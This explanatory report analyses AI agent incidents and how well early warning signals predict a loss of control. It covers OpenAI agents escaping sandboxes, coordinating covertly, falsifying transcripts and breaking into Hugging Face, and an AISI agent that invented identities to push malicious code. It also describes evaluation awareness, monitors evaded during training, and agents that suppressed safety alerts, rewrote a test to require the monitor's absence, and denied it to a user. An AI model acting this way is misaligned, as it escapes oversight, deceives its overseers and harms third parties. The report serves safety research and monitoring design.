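A monitor that only counts events would miss this second trend. Suppose a monitor records about 1,000 unauthorised messages a week during a training run. In the first week, five of them pass on data that another agent should not have, and the rest are stray notes. Ten weeks later, 35 do. Serious cases have risen sevenfold, but even if the extra 30 came on top of the usual total, the count would only rise from 1,000 to 1,030. A count of this size easily varies by 30 from week to week by chance.

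Counting the serious cases separately would reveal the change. This requires someone to decide beforehand that passing data to another agent is worse than leaving a note, and a monitor that can read each message well enough to tell the two apart. OpenAI made its measurements after the intrusion, using methods it had improved in hindsight to catch this kind of behaviour. The measurements show that the trend was in the records, but not that a monitor designed in April would have detected it.

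### Impossible tasks and long runs

ExploitGym offers the clearest numbers on what sets these behaviours off. Its 898 tasks come from real flaws in ordinary programs, the V8 browser engine and the Linux kernel, as *ExploitGym* (2026) explains. The 198 that no OpenAI model had solved supplied 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, and the other 700 supplied 7%. Dividing each share by the number of tasks behind it gives

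$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47,$$

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as a solved one. Since 93% is a rounded figure, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 44 to 51.

If OpenAI counted each task once, the board covered at most about 213 tasks, because 93% of them belong to a set of 198. At most about 15 of the 700 solved tasks, then, came up on the board.

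Tasks that no model has solved are not necessarily impossible. The benchmark creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks, or about 270 to 360, have no intended solution. That is more than the 198 that no model had solved. If the estimate is right, models had at some point produced a correct flag for at least 70 tasks that have no intended solution, presumably by some other route. These would be further examples of a grader rewarding an unintended solution, though the estimate could be too high.

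Longer reasoning had a similar effect. OpenAI gave its agents different reasoning budgets and found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the message board. This can happen without any change in the agent's attitude. If an agent has a 1% chance of finding the board in any given hour, its chance is about 10% over ten hours and 38% over two days, so a short test of the same agent would probably not detect the behaviour.

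This also makes the factor of 47 harder to interpret. An agent with a solvable task may finish early, while an agent with an unsolvable one can go on until its budget runs out. Some of the difference between solved and unsolved tasks may therefore come from time spent searching, and OpenAI does not separate this effect from that of the task being unsolvable. Either way, a developer can find out before a run starts which tasks no model has ever solved and how long each agent may work, and few other warning signs are available that early.

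### Tests by METR and AISI

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR began the list for its Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026 and draws on access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A language model grades each case separately for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection).

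Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent's steps could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcripts or other logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all the cases. By July, OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts, though they had not found a way to alter entries retroactively.

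The 44 cases are a collection, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. METR took 18 from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies shared two anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 come from the system cards for Anthropic's Claude models and three from OpenAI. This difference probably reflects what each company publishes more than how its models behave. METR warns that companies may have kept quiet about much worse incidents, or never noticed them.

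The agents in these cases were usually trying to complete their task. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) summarises the risk report's finding that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to complete the task or appear to have completed it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. An organisation that watches only for signs of attempts to gain power would miss nearly all the cases METR collected.

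In July 2026, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in ten of those runs (about 8%) took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
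|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

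The percentages in the table are less reliable than they look. One agent was responsible for most of the 19 actions. AISI also found that an agent had left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and that later agents had found and used what it left. The runs were therefore not independent. AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that its actions were real.

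AISI's findings partly support the idea that impossible tasks provoke this behaviour. A misconfigured prompt led some agents to believe, wrongly, that they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. But agents in other runs acted the same way even though they had all the instructions they needed. The limits were also unclear. The prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, as OpenAI notes in its account of the runs, but it did not say how agents could use the open internet.

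Anthropic's models acted against real systems four times during cybersecurity evaluations in which they had been told, wrongly, that they had no internet access. The company then scanned past transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This suggests that incidents this serious are rare, but it does not show how often milder precursors occurred.

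The Mythos 5 agent had attempted a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people will later install. AISI next tested for this kind of attack in a simulation, and reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks without authorisation more often than OpenAI's earlier models. According to Socket, Astra also created fake identities in external tests, and sometimes asked for permission and then carried on without getting it.

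OpenAI, by contrast, describes Astra in its system card as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly less likely to get round controls or take other potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. These findings and the earlier ones could both be correct, because they come from different tasks. But a low rate of such actions in ordinary office work is weak evidence of how Astra would behave on a hard hacking task.

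### Whether the precursors follow an order

At OpenAI, the precursors appeared in roughly the order this section lists them. Agents were already cheating on training tasks when, within six days in May, they probed the package server, left the first note there and used an exposed login. They gained administrator rights in June and were experimenting with their own transcripts by July.

These steps come from different agents in different runs, so they are not a sequence that each agent followed. The agent that used the exposed login, for example, already had filtered internet access and needed neither the message board nor a break-in. Concealment may also appear late only because nearly all the transcripts that METR examined date from 7 July or later and would not show earlier tampering.

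The AISI case fits the order poorly. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox, because the agents already had internet access. The agent behind the worst incident covered its tracks once challenged, but it also used deception in the attack, because it needed false identities to get the code approved. In METR's collection, 19 of the 44 cases did not combine overreach with deception, so concealment may never appear at all.

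Most often, an agent meets an obstacle and then tries to get round it. This happened in the spreadsheet task in May, with most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat in July, and in some of AISI's runs. The exceptions are the runs in which agents had what they needed. The absence of an early step therefore offers little reassurance, because an agent with open internet access has no need to probe for a way out, and one that finds a working login may never leave a note.

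### When the metric improves and the goal does not

Systems already in public use can show a related precursor without any break-in. Many of them optimise a metric that stands in for something harder to measure, and the warning sign is that the metric improves while the thing it stands for gets worse. A recent example is OpenAI's chatbot model GPT-4o, which became flattering after an update in 2025. Facebook is an older and simpler example.

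In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would change its News Feed ranking to encourage what it called "meaningful social interactions". A ranking program cannot directly measure how meaningful an interaction is, so Facebook scored posts by the responses they were likely to attract. In 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported from leaked internal documents that a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30.

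Arguments produce a lot of substantial comments, so a post that started one could score higher than a post that friends simply enjoyed. According to the Journal, publishers and European political parties told Facebook that the new ranking rewarded negative and divisive material, and some parties said they had changed what they posted in response. Facebook's own researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. The company replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions. That is surely true, but it does not answer the narrower complaint that the score rewarded arguments.

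This resembles reward hacking, except that people did much of the searching. The ranking program promoted whatever scored well, and publishers and parties learned what that was. No single post would have looked anomalous in a log, and a higher score would have looked like success. The evidence against the metric came from complaints and from research on the content itself. To notice this kind of precursor, a company needs a measure of its goal that the system isn't optimising for, such as user surveys or human review of a random sample of posts. It also has to treat a growing gap between that measure and the metric as a warning.

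## Whether early signals can predict a loss of control

Warnings from May are easy to find once one knows what happened in July. Showing that a signal predicts a loss of control requires counting how often one followed the signal and comparing that with how often one occurred without it. For example, OpenAI's agents left notes for one another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such notes appeared in 200 training runs and that four of those runs later led to a serious incident, a rate of 2%. If 40 of 2,000 runs without notes also led to one, the rate would be the same, and the notes would not help predict incidents even though they came before all four in the first group. If only four of the 2,000 did, runs with notes would be ten times as likely to lead to a serious incident. OpenAI has not published the counts needed to decide between these cases.

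A convincing test also has to specify the signal before anyone knows the outcome, measure the outcome independently, and show that the signal predicts better than a simpler guess, such as assuming that the most capable model is the most dangerous. Researchers have two main approaches. One is to run a model through many behavioural tests and combine the results into a score. The other is to look for statistical patterns that many kinds of system, from lakes to financial markets, may show before an abrupt change.

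### A score made of three factors

Huang and colleagues start from theories in psychology and criminology that explain harmful conduct by motive, ability and weak control occurring together. They give each model three marks between 0 and 1. Misaligned motive ($M$) is the pursuit of aims that people did not intend, harm-enabling capability ($C$) is the ability to act on such aims, and monitoring evasion ($E$) is the ability to carry on despite a monitor. The loss-of-control score is their product:

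$$\text{LoC} = M \times C \times E$$

The three factors consist of 13 aspects. Motive covers curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and sycophancy. Capability covers autonomy, hacking, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Evasion covers situational awareness, deliberately hiding an ability (sandbagging), deception, persuasion, and sabotage of the monitor.

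Huang and colleagues measure these aspects with 29 tasks. In one self-preservation task, they pick dilemmas that a model answers the same way every time, add that its usual answer would threaten the model's survival, and count how often it switches. In one sandbagging task, they ask the same questions about hazardous knowledge twice, once labeled as a monitored test and once as unmonitored use, and measure how much lower the model's accuracy is under the test label. They average the task scores to score each aspect, then average the aspect scores to score each factor.

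They multiply the factors because they regard each one as necessary. A model with bad motives and great ability is still controllable if a monitor always catches it. Three invented models show how much this matters:

| Model | $M$ | $C$ | $E$ | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.072 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.084 |

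Model A ranks first by the average and last by the product. If its evasion mark rose by just 0.1, to 0.2, its product would double to 0.144, the highest of the three, while its average would rise only slightly, to 0.63.

The same reasoning counts against the average that Huang and colleagues use one level down, where they combine five aspects of evasion into $E$. An agent needs only one way past a monitor, but a model that scores 0.9 for deception and zero for the other four aspects gets $E = 0.18$, lower than a model that scores 0.3 on all five. For aspects that can substitute for one another, the highest score might be a better summary than the mean.

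### How well the score predicted failures

Huang and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, each with 20 variants, for a total of 400 cases. In these scenarios, an agent might extend its own abilities without permission, sabotage a competitor, pursue a hidden aim or conspire with other agents. A case counted as a failure only if the agent took the harmful action and the monitor, OpenAI's older model GPT-4.1, missed it. The validation covered 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and their overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17.

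Across the 13 models, the score had a correlation of 0.84 with the average failure rate, so it accounted for about 71% of the variation between models ($0.84^2$). Across all model-scenario pairs, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for about 32% of the variation. Within each of the four kinds of scenario, the correlation was between 0.51 and 0.64. The score therefore predicts a model's overall risk better than it predicts which situations will go wrong.

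The first correlation is based on only thirteen models, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.54 to 0.95 by the usual approximation. Even that interval assumes the models are independent, but five of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Huang and colleagues observe that capability alone does not explain the ranking, but they do not report how well capability, or a plain average of the three factors, would have predicted the same failures.

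The way they built the scenarios is a more serious problem. Each scenario combines one aspect from each factor, and they compare it with a score based on those same aspects. For example, one of the deception tasks measures how often a model can explain away a suspicious action to a monitor, and several scenarios require an agent to do the same. Part of the correlation may exist only because both tests measure the same skill. That would still be useful, because the component tests are cheaper to run than long simulations, but it would not show that they can predict an event that nobody designed.

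Some of the prompts also push the agent towards the harmful act. In one scenario, the agent's instructions include saving a hidden copy of some malware before deleting the original, so an agent that "fails" there is partly following instructions. GPT-4.1 served as the monitor and also, in a separate role with access to the full log, as the judge of whether the harmful act took place. A stronger monitor would probably catch more, though the improvement might differ between models.

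The best evidence that the score tracks a cause comes from an intervention. Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B extra training on the three motive aspects where it had scored worst, and its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. Telling the monitor which forms of evasion to expect lowered the rate to 30%, and both measures together lowered it to 22%. The experiment covered only one model, and training on all five motive aspects lowered failures just as much but reduced general ability more. Still, changing the components changed the failure rate, which a coincidence in timing would not explain.

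None of this would have helped much on 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide whether to stop a run. Such a score describes a model, but the behaviour of OpenAI's agents also depended heavily on their instructions and harness. The simulated cases also cannot show whether high scores precede real incidents, and neither model behind the July intrusion was among the 13 models scored.

### Statistics of systems near a tipping point

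The second approach looks for statistical signs that a system is approaching an abrupt transition, and it needs no theory of what an agent wants. *Learning from the past* (2024) recounts that Scheffer and colleagues proposed watching two simple statistics for such signs in 2009. Both rely on critical slowing down, in which a system close to losing its stability takes longer to recover from small disturbances.

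The simplest model has one quantity, $x_t$, which measures how far the system is from its normal level at time $t$:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + \text{noise}$$

Here $a$ (between 0 and 1) is the share of a disturbance that survives to the next step, and the noise has mean zero and variance $s^2$. The noise is independent of $x_t$, so the variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x_{t+1}) = a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_t) + s^2$$

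Once the system has settled into its usual fluctuations, the variance is the same at every step. Call it $V$. Then $V = a^2V + s^2$, and so

$$V = \frac{s^2}{1-a^2}.$$

| $a$ | Variance | Steps for a disturbance to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.33s^2$ | 1 |
| 0.8 | $2.78s^2$ | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | $5.26s^2$ | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | $10.3s^2$ | 13.5 |

The variance rises nearly eightfold from the first row to the last, although the noise is the same in every row. The other statistic is lag-1 autocorrelation, which *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) defines as the correlation between values one time step apart. In this model it equals $a$, so it also rises. At $a = 1$, disturbances no longer fade and the variance grows without limit.

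Early warning signals have a mixed record in other fields. Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, describes systems in which variance and autocorrelation fall before a regime switch because the forces holding the system in place strengthen. Noise can also push a system that is still stable into another state. *Anticipating regime shifts in gene expression* (2015) examines such a case and repeats an earlier warning that these statistics "are not a panacea". *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019) reports a negative result in its title.

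For the method to work on AI agents, a developer would need to measure a quantity that hovers around a steady level, such as the daily share of agents that probe servers outside their task. Penalties in training, a network filter or something else would have to bring that share back down after it rose. This corrective effect would also have to weaken gradually, and the developer would have to measure the share at intervals much shorter than the time the effect took to weaken.

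Training does not fit this description well, because it is meant to change the model, and developers also change the tasks and tools during training. The events at OpenAI do not fit it well either. The flaw that gave agents administrator rights in June changed what they could do all at once, so there was no gradual weakening to measure.

Data would also be scarce. The standard error of an estimate of $a$ from $n$ readings is roughly $\sqrt{(1-a^2)/n}$. If someone had taken daily readings over the 60 days before the break-in at Hugging Face and compared three 20-day windows, the standard error in each window would have been about 0.19 at $a = 0.5$ and 0.13 at $a = 0.8$. Even a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 between two windows would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

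The message board is a better candidate for tipping-point statistics. If each agent on a board draws in $R$ others on average, and $R$ is below 1, a burst of activity that starts with one agent reaches an average of $1/(1-R)$ agents before it dies out. That average is two agents at $R = 0.5$ and 20 at $R = 0.95$. If $R$ is above 1, a burst can grow until no agents are left to recruit. Growing bursts in May and June might therefore have been a statistical warning that $R$ was approaching 1. This is speculation, since OpenAI has not published their sizes, and by July a burst could grow large within hours. Nobody seems to have published a test of tipping-point statistics on the training of a large language model or on a population of agents.

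### Models that recognise a test

Even a signal that predicts well today may stop doing so. Most behavioural scores come from tests, and a test is informative only if the model would behave much the same outside it. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of the three commercial families. Scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic's models, from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google's and from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI's.

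These figures depend on how researchers question the models. Li and colleagues found that a set of questions that works for one model can lower another's score by up to 0.08, which is more than some of the gaps between models. They also found that every model judged transcripts written by Claude models to be more like real use, whatever the task. Because they asked the models directly, the results are closer to an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted.

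Reading a model's chain of thought gives only a minimum estimate of how often it recognises a test, because it can recognise one without writing so. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) describes a model that researchers had trained to behave differently under oversight. That model mentioned a possible test in 0 to 1% of episodes, compared with 6 to 23% for the original model and a control, so the low rate did not show that it would behave the same way without oversight. The rate can also change with the training method. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Bharadwaj and Kirk followed the open model OLMo-3 through its training and found that such remarks increased with fine-tuning on examples, decreased with training on preferences, and increased again with reinforcement learning.

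Whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour is less settled. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert behaviour, and adding reasoning about a test reduced it. Anthropic found a similar but weaker effect in Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Some kinds of misbehaviour rose modestly when researchers damped the model's internal representations of being tested. However, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found little causal effect in open reasoning models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the effect of steering this awareness varies in size and direction between models.

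In the July intrusion, awareness of being tested made the agents' behavior worse, because their beliefs about the scorer seem to have driven much of the attack. So a developer cannot simply assume that a model behaves better in tests and correct for that.

Little in the newest models suggests that the problem will shrink. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's outputs express suspicion of being tested significantly more often than those of its earlier models. Anthropic also saw hints of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grades in Claude Opus 4.8. Their effects on behaviour appeared modest, but the company called them trends worth watching.

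### Signals that training removes

A developer who finds a good signal of reward hacking will be tempted to penalise it during training. The model can then avoid the penalty by giving up reward hacking or by continuing it in a form that the monitor misses.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a loophole that let it pass without solving them. They penalised the model whenever a monitor flagged possible cheating, and ran each condition ten times. One monitor was a second language model that read the answers, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. With either monitor, most runs still ended in reward hacking.

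A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would hold up during training. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random, and these did as well as or better than the real ones, even when they were less accurate. A real monitor's mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn to exploit during training, while random mistakes have no such pattern. Under a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, an honest attempt had a higher expected reward (about 1.25) than cheating (about 0.8).

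The signal can also fade when the behaviour does not return. Wong and colleagues built a probe from examples of cheating in their first three runs, and it suppressed cheating both when they repeated those runs and in seven new ones. But in the new runs, the model's internal activity shifted so that the probe's score fell by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, which meant the probe had become less sensitive without any visible change in the model's behaviour. The study also found that including easier problems in training could reduce cheating, and that in two other settings some redesigned monitors brought cheating back down to its level before training.

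*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) shows that the signal itself may reveal little afterwards. Zhou and Tao gave a small Llama model programming problems with one visible test, which it could pass by writing in the expected answer. Models that do this tend to settle on their answer early in their reasoning, so the researchers penalised early commitment. They counted an answer as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

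| Penalty on early commitment | Median signal after training | Hacked answers, by run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 98% |
| Measured at five points | 0 in all three runs | 16%, 88%, 94% |
| Measured at one point | 0 in all three runs | 9%, 13%, 93% |

The runs in each of the last two rows differed only in their random seed. In the bad runs, the model put off committing to its answer until after the point of measurement, then gave the same kind of answer as before. Judged by the signal alone, all six runs looked equally successful. A third signal, from a probe, failed because Zhou and Tao had validated it at one position in the text but the training program read it at another, where it was close to zero from the first step. All three runs with this signal ended with at least 95% hacked answers.

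Both studies used small models and short training, so their percentages are weak evidence about OpenAI's systems. But Zhou and Tao's proposal to monitor behaviour with a separate check that plays no part in training should still apply to those systems.

A good result is hard to judge without such a check, as GPT-6 Astra shows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test, informed by the Hugging Face incident, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task. Without the public product's safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Astra may have become better at staying within its limits, although it did not always do so in AISI's simulation. It may also recognise this kind of test, or have learned to pass it without behaving the same way in other settings. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to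 say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

Reading Astra's reasoning may not settle the matter. According to the card, Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that Astra also does better on ExploitGym while writing far less, and argues that it may notice tests without mentioning them. The critique infers this from how little Astra writes and has no direct evidence of hidden awareness. But OpenAI also cautions that reasoning about grading and oversight may not stay legible in the chain of thought as training continues.

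## What developers' monitoring did and did not see

OpenAI's records preserved most of the signals its agents left between April and July 2026, so the company could later date them to the minute, but few raised an alert at the time. Each kind of monitor covers only some of the evidence, and the kind best suited to this behaviour was not running on the tests that led to the intrusion.

### What each kind of monitor can see

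Network monitors track which machines exchange traffic, and identity monitors track which logins people and programs use and what those logins allow. Both compare activity with fixed rules or a usual pattern, so they can catch a human intruder and an agent in the same way. In the invented case of the payroll server, they would show the four-second connection at 02:14 and the login behind it. Two of OpenAI's alerts were of this type: the port sweep of 27 June and the unusual requests about access rights on 19 July.

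Network monitors are much worse at detecting misuse when an agent already has access. The agents wrote the notes on May's message board using the login OpenAI had issued them, so their activity would have looked much like ordinary use to a network monitor.

An action log lists the commands an agent ran and the files it opened. It would show what the agent did on the payroll server but not why, and any problem it records goes unnoticed unless a person or a program reads the log. The file of 20 April was in OpenAI's records from the start, but apparently nobody recognized it as a warning until investigators searched backwards for the earliest one.

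In chain-of-thought review, a second model reads the agent's reasoning along with its actions and flags anything that looks wrong. The reasoning might show that the payroll agent was only fetching a file. This kind of review can also cover far more activity than people can. OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal coding agents ran on the company's GPT-5.4 model and reviewed tens of millions of interactions, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*.

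OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for its customers, explains that monitoring runs asynchronously, so the agent does not wait for the verdict. The monitor can stop a conversation, but the agent may already have taken the action that triggered the flag. Auto-review, by contrast, makes the agent wait. The guide also warns that monitoring can miss problems and can flag legitimate activity, so a flag is only a reason for someone to investigate.

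People are still better at working out what a long record means, but they are slow. For METR's inquiry into the intrusion, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits to study about 1,300 transcripts, mostly delegating the reading to AI agents. That comes to around $300 a transcript, which overstates the cost of routine monitoring because the credits also paid for experiments and repeated analyses. Even at a hundredth of that price, reading 20,000 transcripts from one large experiment would cost $60,000.

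### Monitoring built for one use and absent from another

OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors before July but, according to its technical report, used them mainly for internal coding with its frontier models rather than for research workloads. The hacking evaluations ran without the monitors and without the filters and instructions in OpenAI's products, so the agents in them had the fewest restraints and some of the weakest supervision.

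OpenAI paused the long-horizon model after the GitHub posting. Before restoring limited access with a new session monitor, it replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, according to Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards*. The new system caught significantly more misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated the remaining failures as low in severity. In one, the model explored other computing resources for no clear reason.

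OpenAI said on 20 July that it had restored limited access several weeks earlier. If so, the session monitor was probably already covering employees' work with one unreleased model when the ExploitGym agents broke into Hugging Face. Those agents had no such monitor. OpenAI published its account of the pause the same day its responders found the Hugging Face logins.

OpenAI probably had the technical means to monitor the training and evaluation of its frontier models earlier. By 26 August, it reported that it had put chain-of-thought monitoring on both, with the goal of covering every workload in which a model can use tools. The company had probably built monitors where its employees worked alongside agents and relied on the sandbox everywhere else, which would have been reasonable if the sandbox had worked.

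A figure for monitoring coverage can make this kind of gap look small. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a week and monitors 990,000 of them, leaving out 10,000 hacking evaluations. Its coverage is 99%. Now suppose an unmonitored session is 100 times as likely to cause a serious incident. The 10,000 sessions then carry as much risk as a million ordinary ones, and about half of all serious incidents will happen where nobody is looking:

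$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 100}{10{,}000 \times 100 + 990{,}000} \approx 50\%$$

The numbers are invented, but a factor of 100 is plausible, given the hundredfold drop when OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with its product's safeguards. A coverage figure weighted by risk would be more useful than an unweighted one, although the developer would have to estimate the risks before seeing the incidents.

Monitoring coverage also requires a complete list of what is running. During the clean-up, OpenAI staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all workloads using the family of research models behind the intrusion. The company then found another version from the same family, with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. For those six days, OpenAI was wrong about where its models were active, even while it was looking for them.

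### Working out which agent did what

When many agents share a credential, the server's log records them all under the same name. OpenAI had foreseen problems of this kind, and its technical report lists "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions" among the risks its sandbox controls were supposed to address. Yet many of its research workloads shared one credential for the package server by design.

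Removing the shared login after the July outage left agents with other ways to act under names that OpenAI had not assigned to them. By 9 July, agents had obtained anonymous access tokens for the rebuilt server that were valid for a year. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

Even if every action could have been traced to the agent that took it, the larger pattern would have been hard to see, because the agents delegated work to one another. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, METR found that nine of the agents had at some point received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. Because the sample is small, the true share among agents on the board could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. A reviewer who opened one of those nine transcripts would have seen an agent helping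 with a request, but not how many others were doing the same or who had started it.

The main coordinator was an agent that called itself PHASEONE, followed by a suffix. METR's investigators at first thought the name referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent. On-call staff would have had much less time to work this out while an evaluation was still running.

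Poor attribution explains less of what happened on 27 June. Responders knew which evaluation the port sweep came from, and they could have stopped it without knowing which agent was responsible. Knowing more about the individual agents would mainly have helped responders judge how serious the activity was. For instance, they might have noticed that one agent had created administrator accounts the evening before.

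Attribution was even harder outside OpenAI because the agents used other people's accounts and relayed their traffic through other companies' services. OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection only by comparing their findings.

### Records that agents can alter

Even a good monitor will reach a false conclusion if the record it reads is false. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, where the transcript showed a different action from the one the agent had taken. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive.

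METR's 7% covers only agents that had used the message board, where they shared methods for doing this. OpenAI's assurance covers only the attempts OpenAI observed, and it would be least likely to observe a successful one. METR did not check the assurance, because confirming claims in OpenAI's report was outside its remit.

Since the agents did not hide these plans in their chains of thought, a practical test is to compare the chains of thought with the logs. If the two show different actions, one of them is wrong. Developers can find out which by checking a third record that the agent cannot reach, such as traffic captured outside the sandbox. OpenAI plans to add sensors on the machines that host its agents, which would provide such a record as long as agents cannot take over those machines as they did on 19 July.

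Some records are unreliable because the agent writes them itself, including the summaries that a reviewer short of time will often read first. In September, OpenAI published six cases of misbehaviour alongside its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. In one, found on 9 July, several instances of a model in the GPT-5.6 series had put instructions into summaries of their work to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour from the user, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. In another, found a month later, an unreleased research model had inserted unrelated instructions into 27 summaries.

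### The monitors that agents switched off

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring while doing routine software work. Neither agent was attacking anything. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) gives the fullest account of the report.

In the first case, on 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build evaluation tasks from employee feedback in a Slack channel, and told it not to post in Slack while it searched. When the monitor for this work stalled, the agent considered whether the ban also covered automatic safety alerts. It decided that the alerts were exempt, and a subagent (a second agent it had assigned to part of the task) agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then changed its mind and ordered the subagent to suppress the alerts.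 After that, the monitor continued to record its findings, but no alert reached a human. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra was copying part of one program into another, with instructions to leave the user's existing tools alone. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When it passed the job to a subagent, it weakened this instruction to keeping the monitoring "as appropriate" to the code it was copying. Both the first agent and the subagent took the phrase as permission to leave the monitor out. They also replaced an automated test that required monitoring with one that passed only if monitoring was absent, so the test would have failed if an engineer had later put the monitor back. When the user asked directly whether the first agent had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

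A developer would need different checks to find these two failures. In the first case, detection worked but the alert was missing, so a daily comparison of recorded findings with delivered alerts would have revealed the problem. In the second, there was nothing to compare, so a check has to start from a list of programs that should have a monitor and look for those without one.

Both cases are also evidence against relying on an agent's own answers for oversight. The first agent gave an accurate but useless answer, and the second gave a false one. The subagent had raised the correct objection in one conversation and another agent had raised it in the other, but it did not reach any person.

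OpenAI had seen several other cases in which an agent remained monitored but launched new software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI did not give either October case its highest severity rating, the only one that immediately pages its security team, and no automatic control stopped either run.

The company has since told its auto-review system to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require, for each category of workload, a written argument that its monitoring is adequate, and to automatically shut down any workload that doesn't meet this requirement.

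OpenAI wrote that "we don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior". The models may not understand why monitoring matters and may treat the monitor like any other component that gets in the way of an instruction. Or they may have some tendency to escape monitoring and look for reasons to justify it. The Straits Times reports that the company is testing for such a tendency (*OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*).

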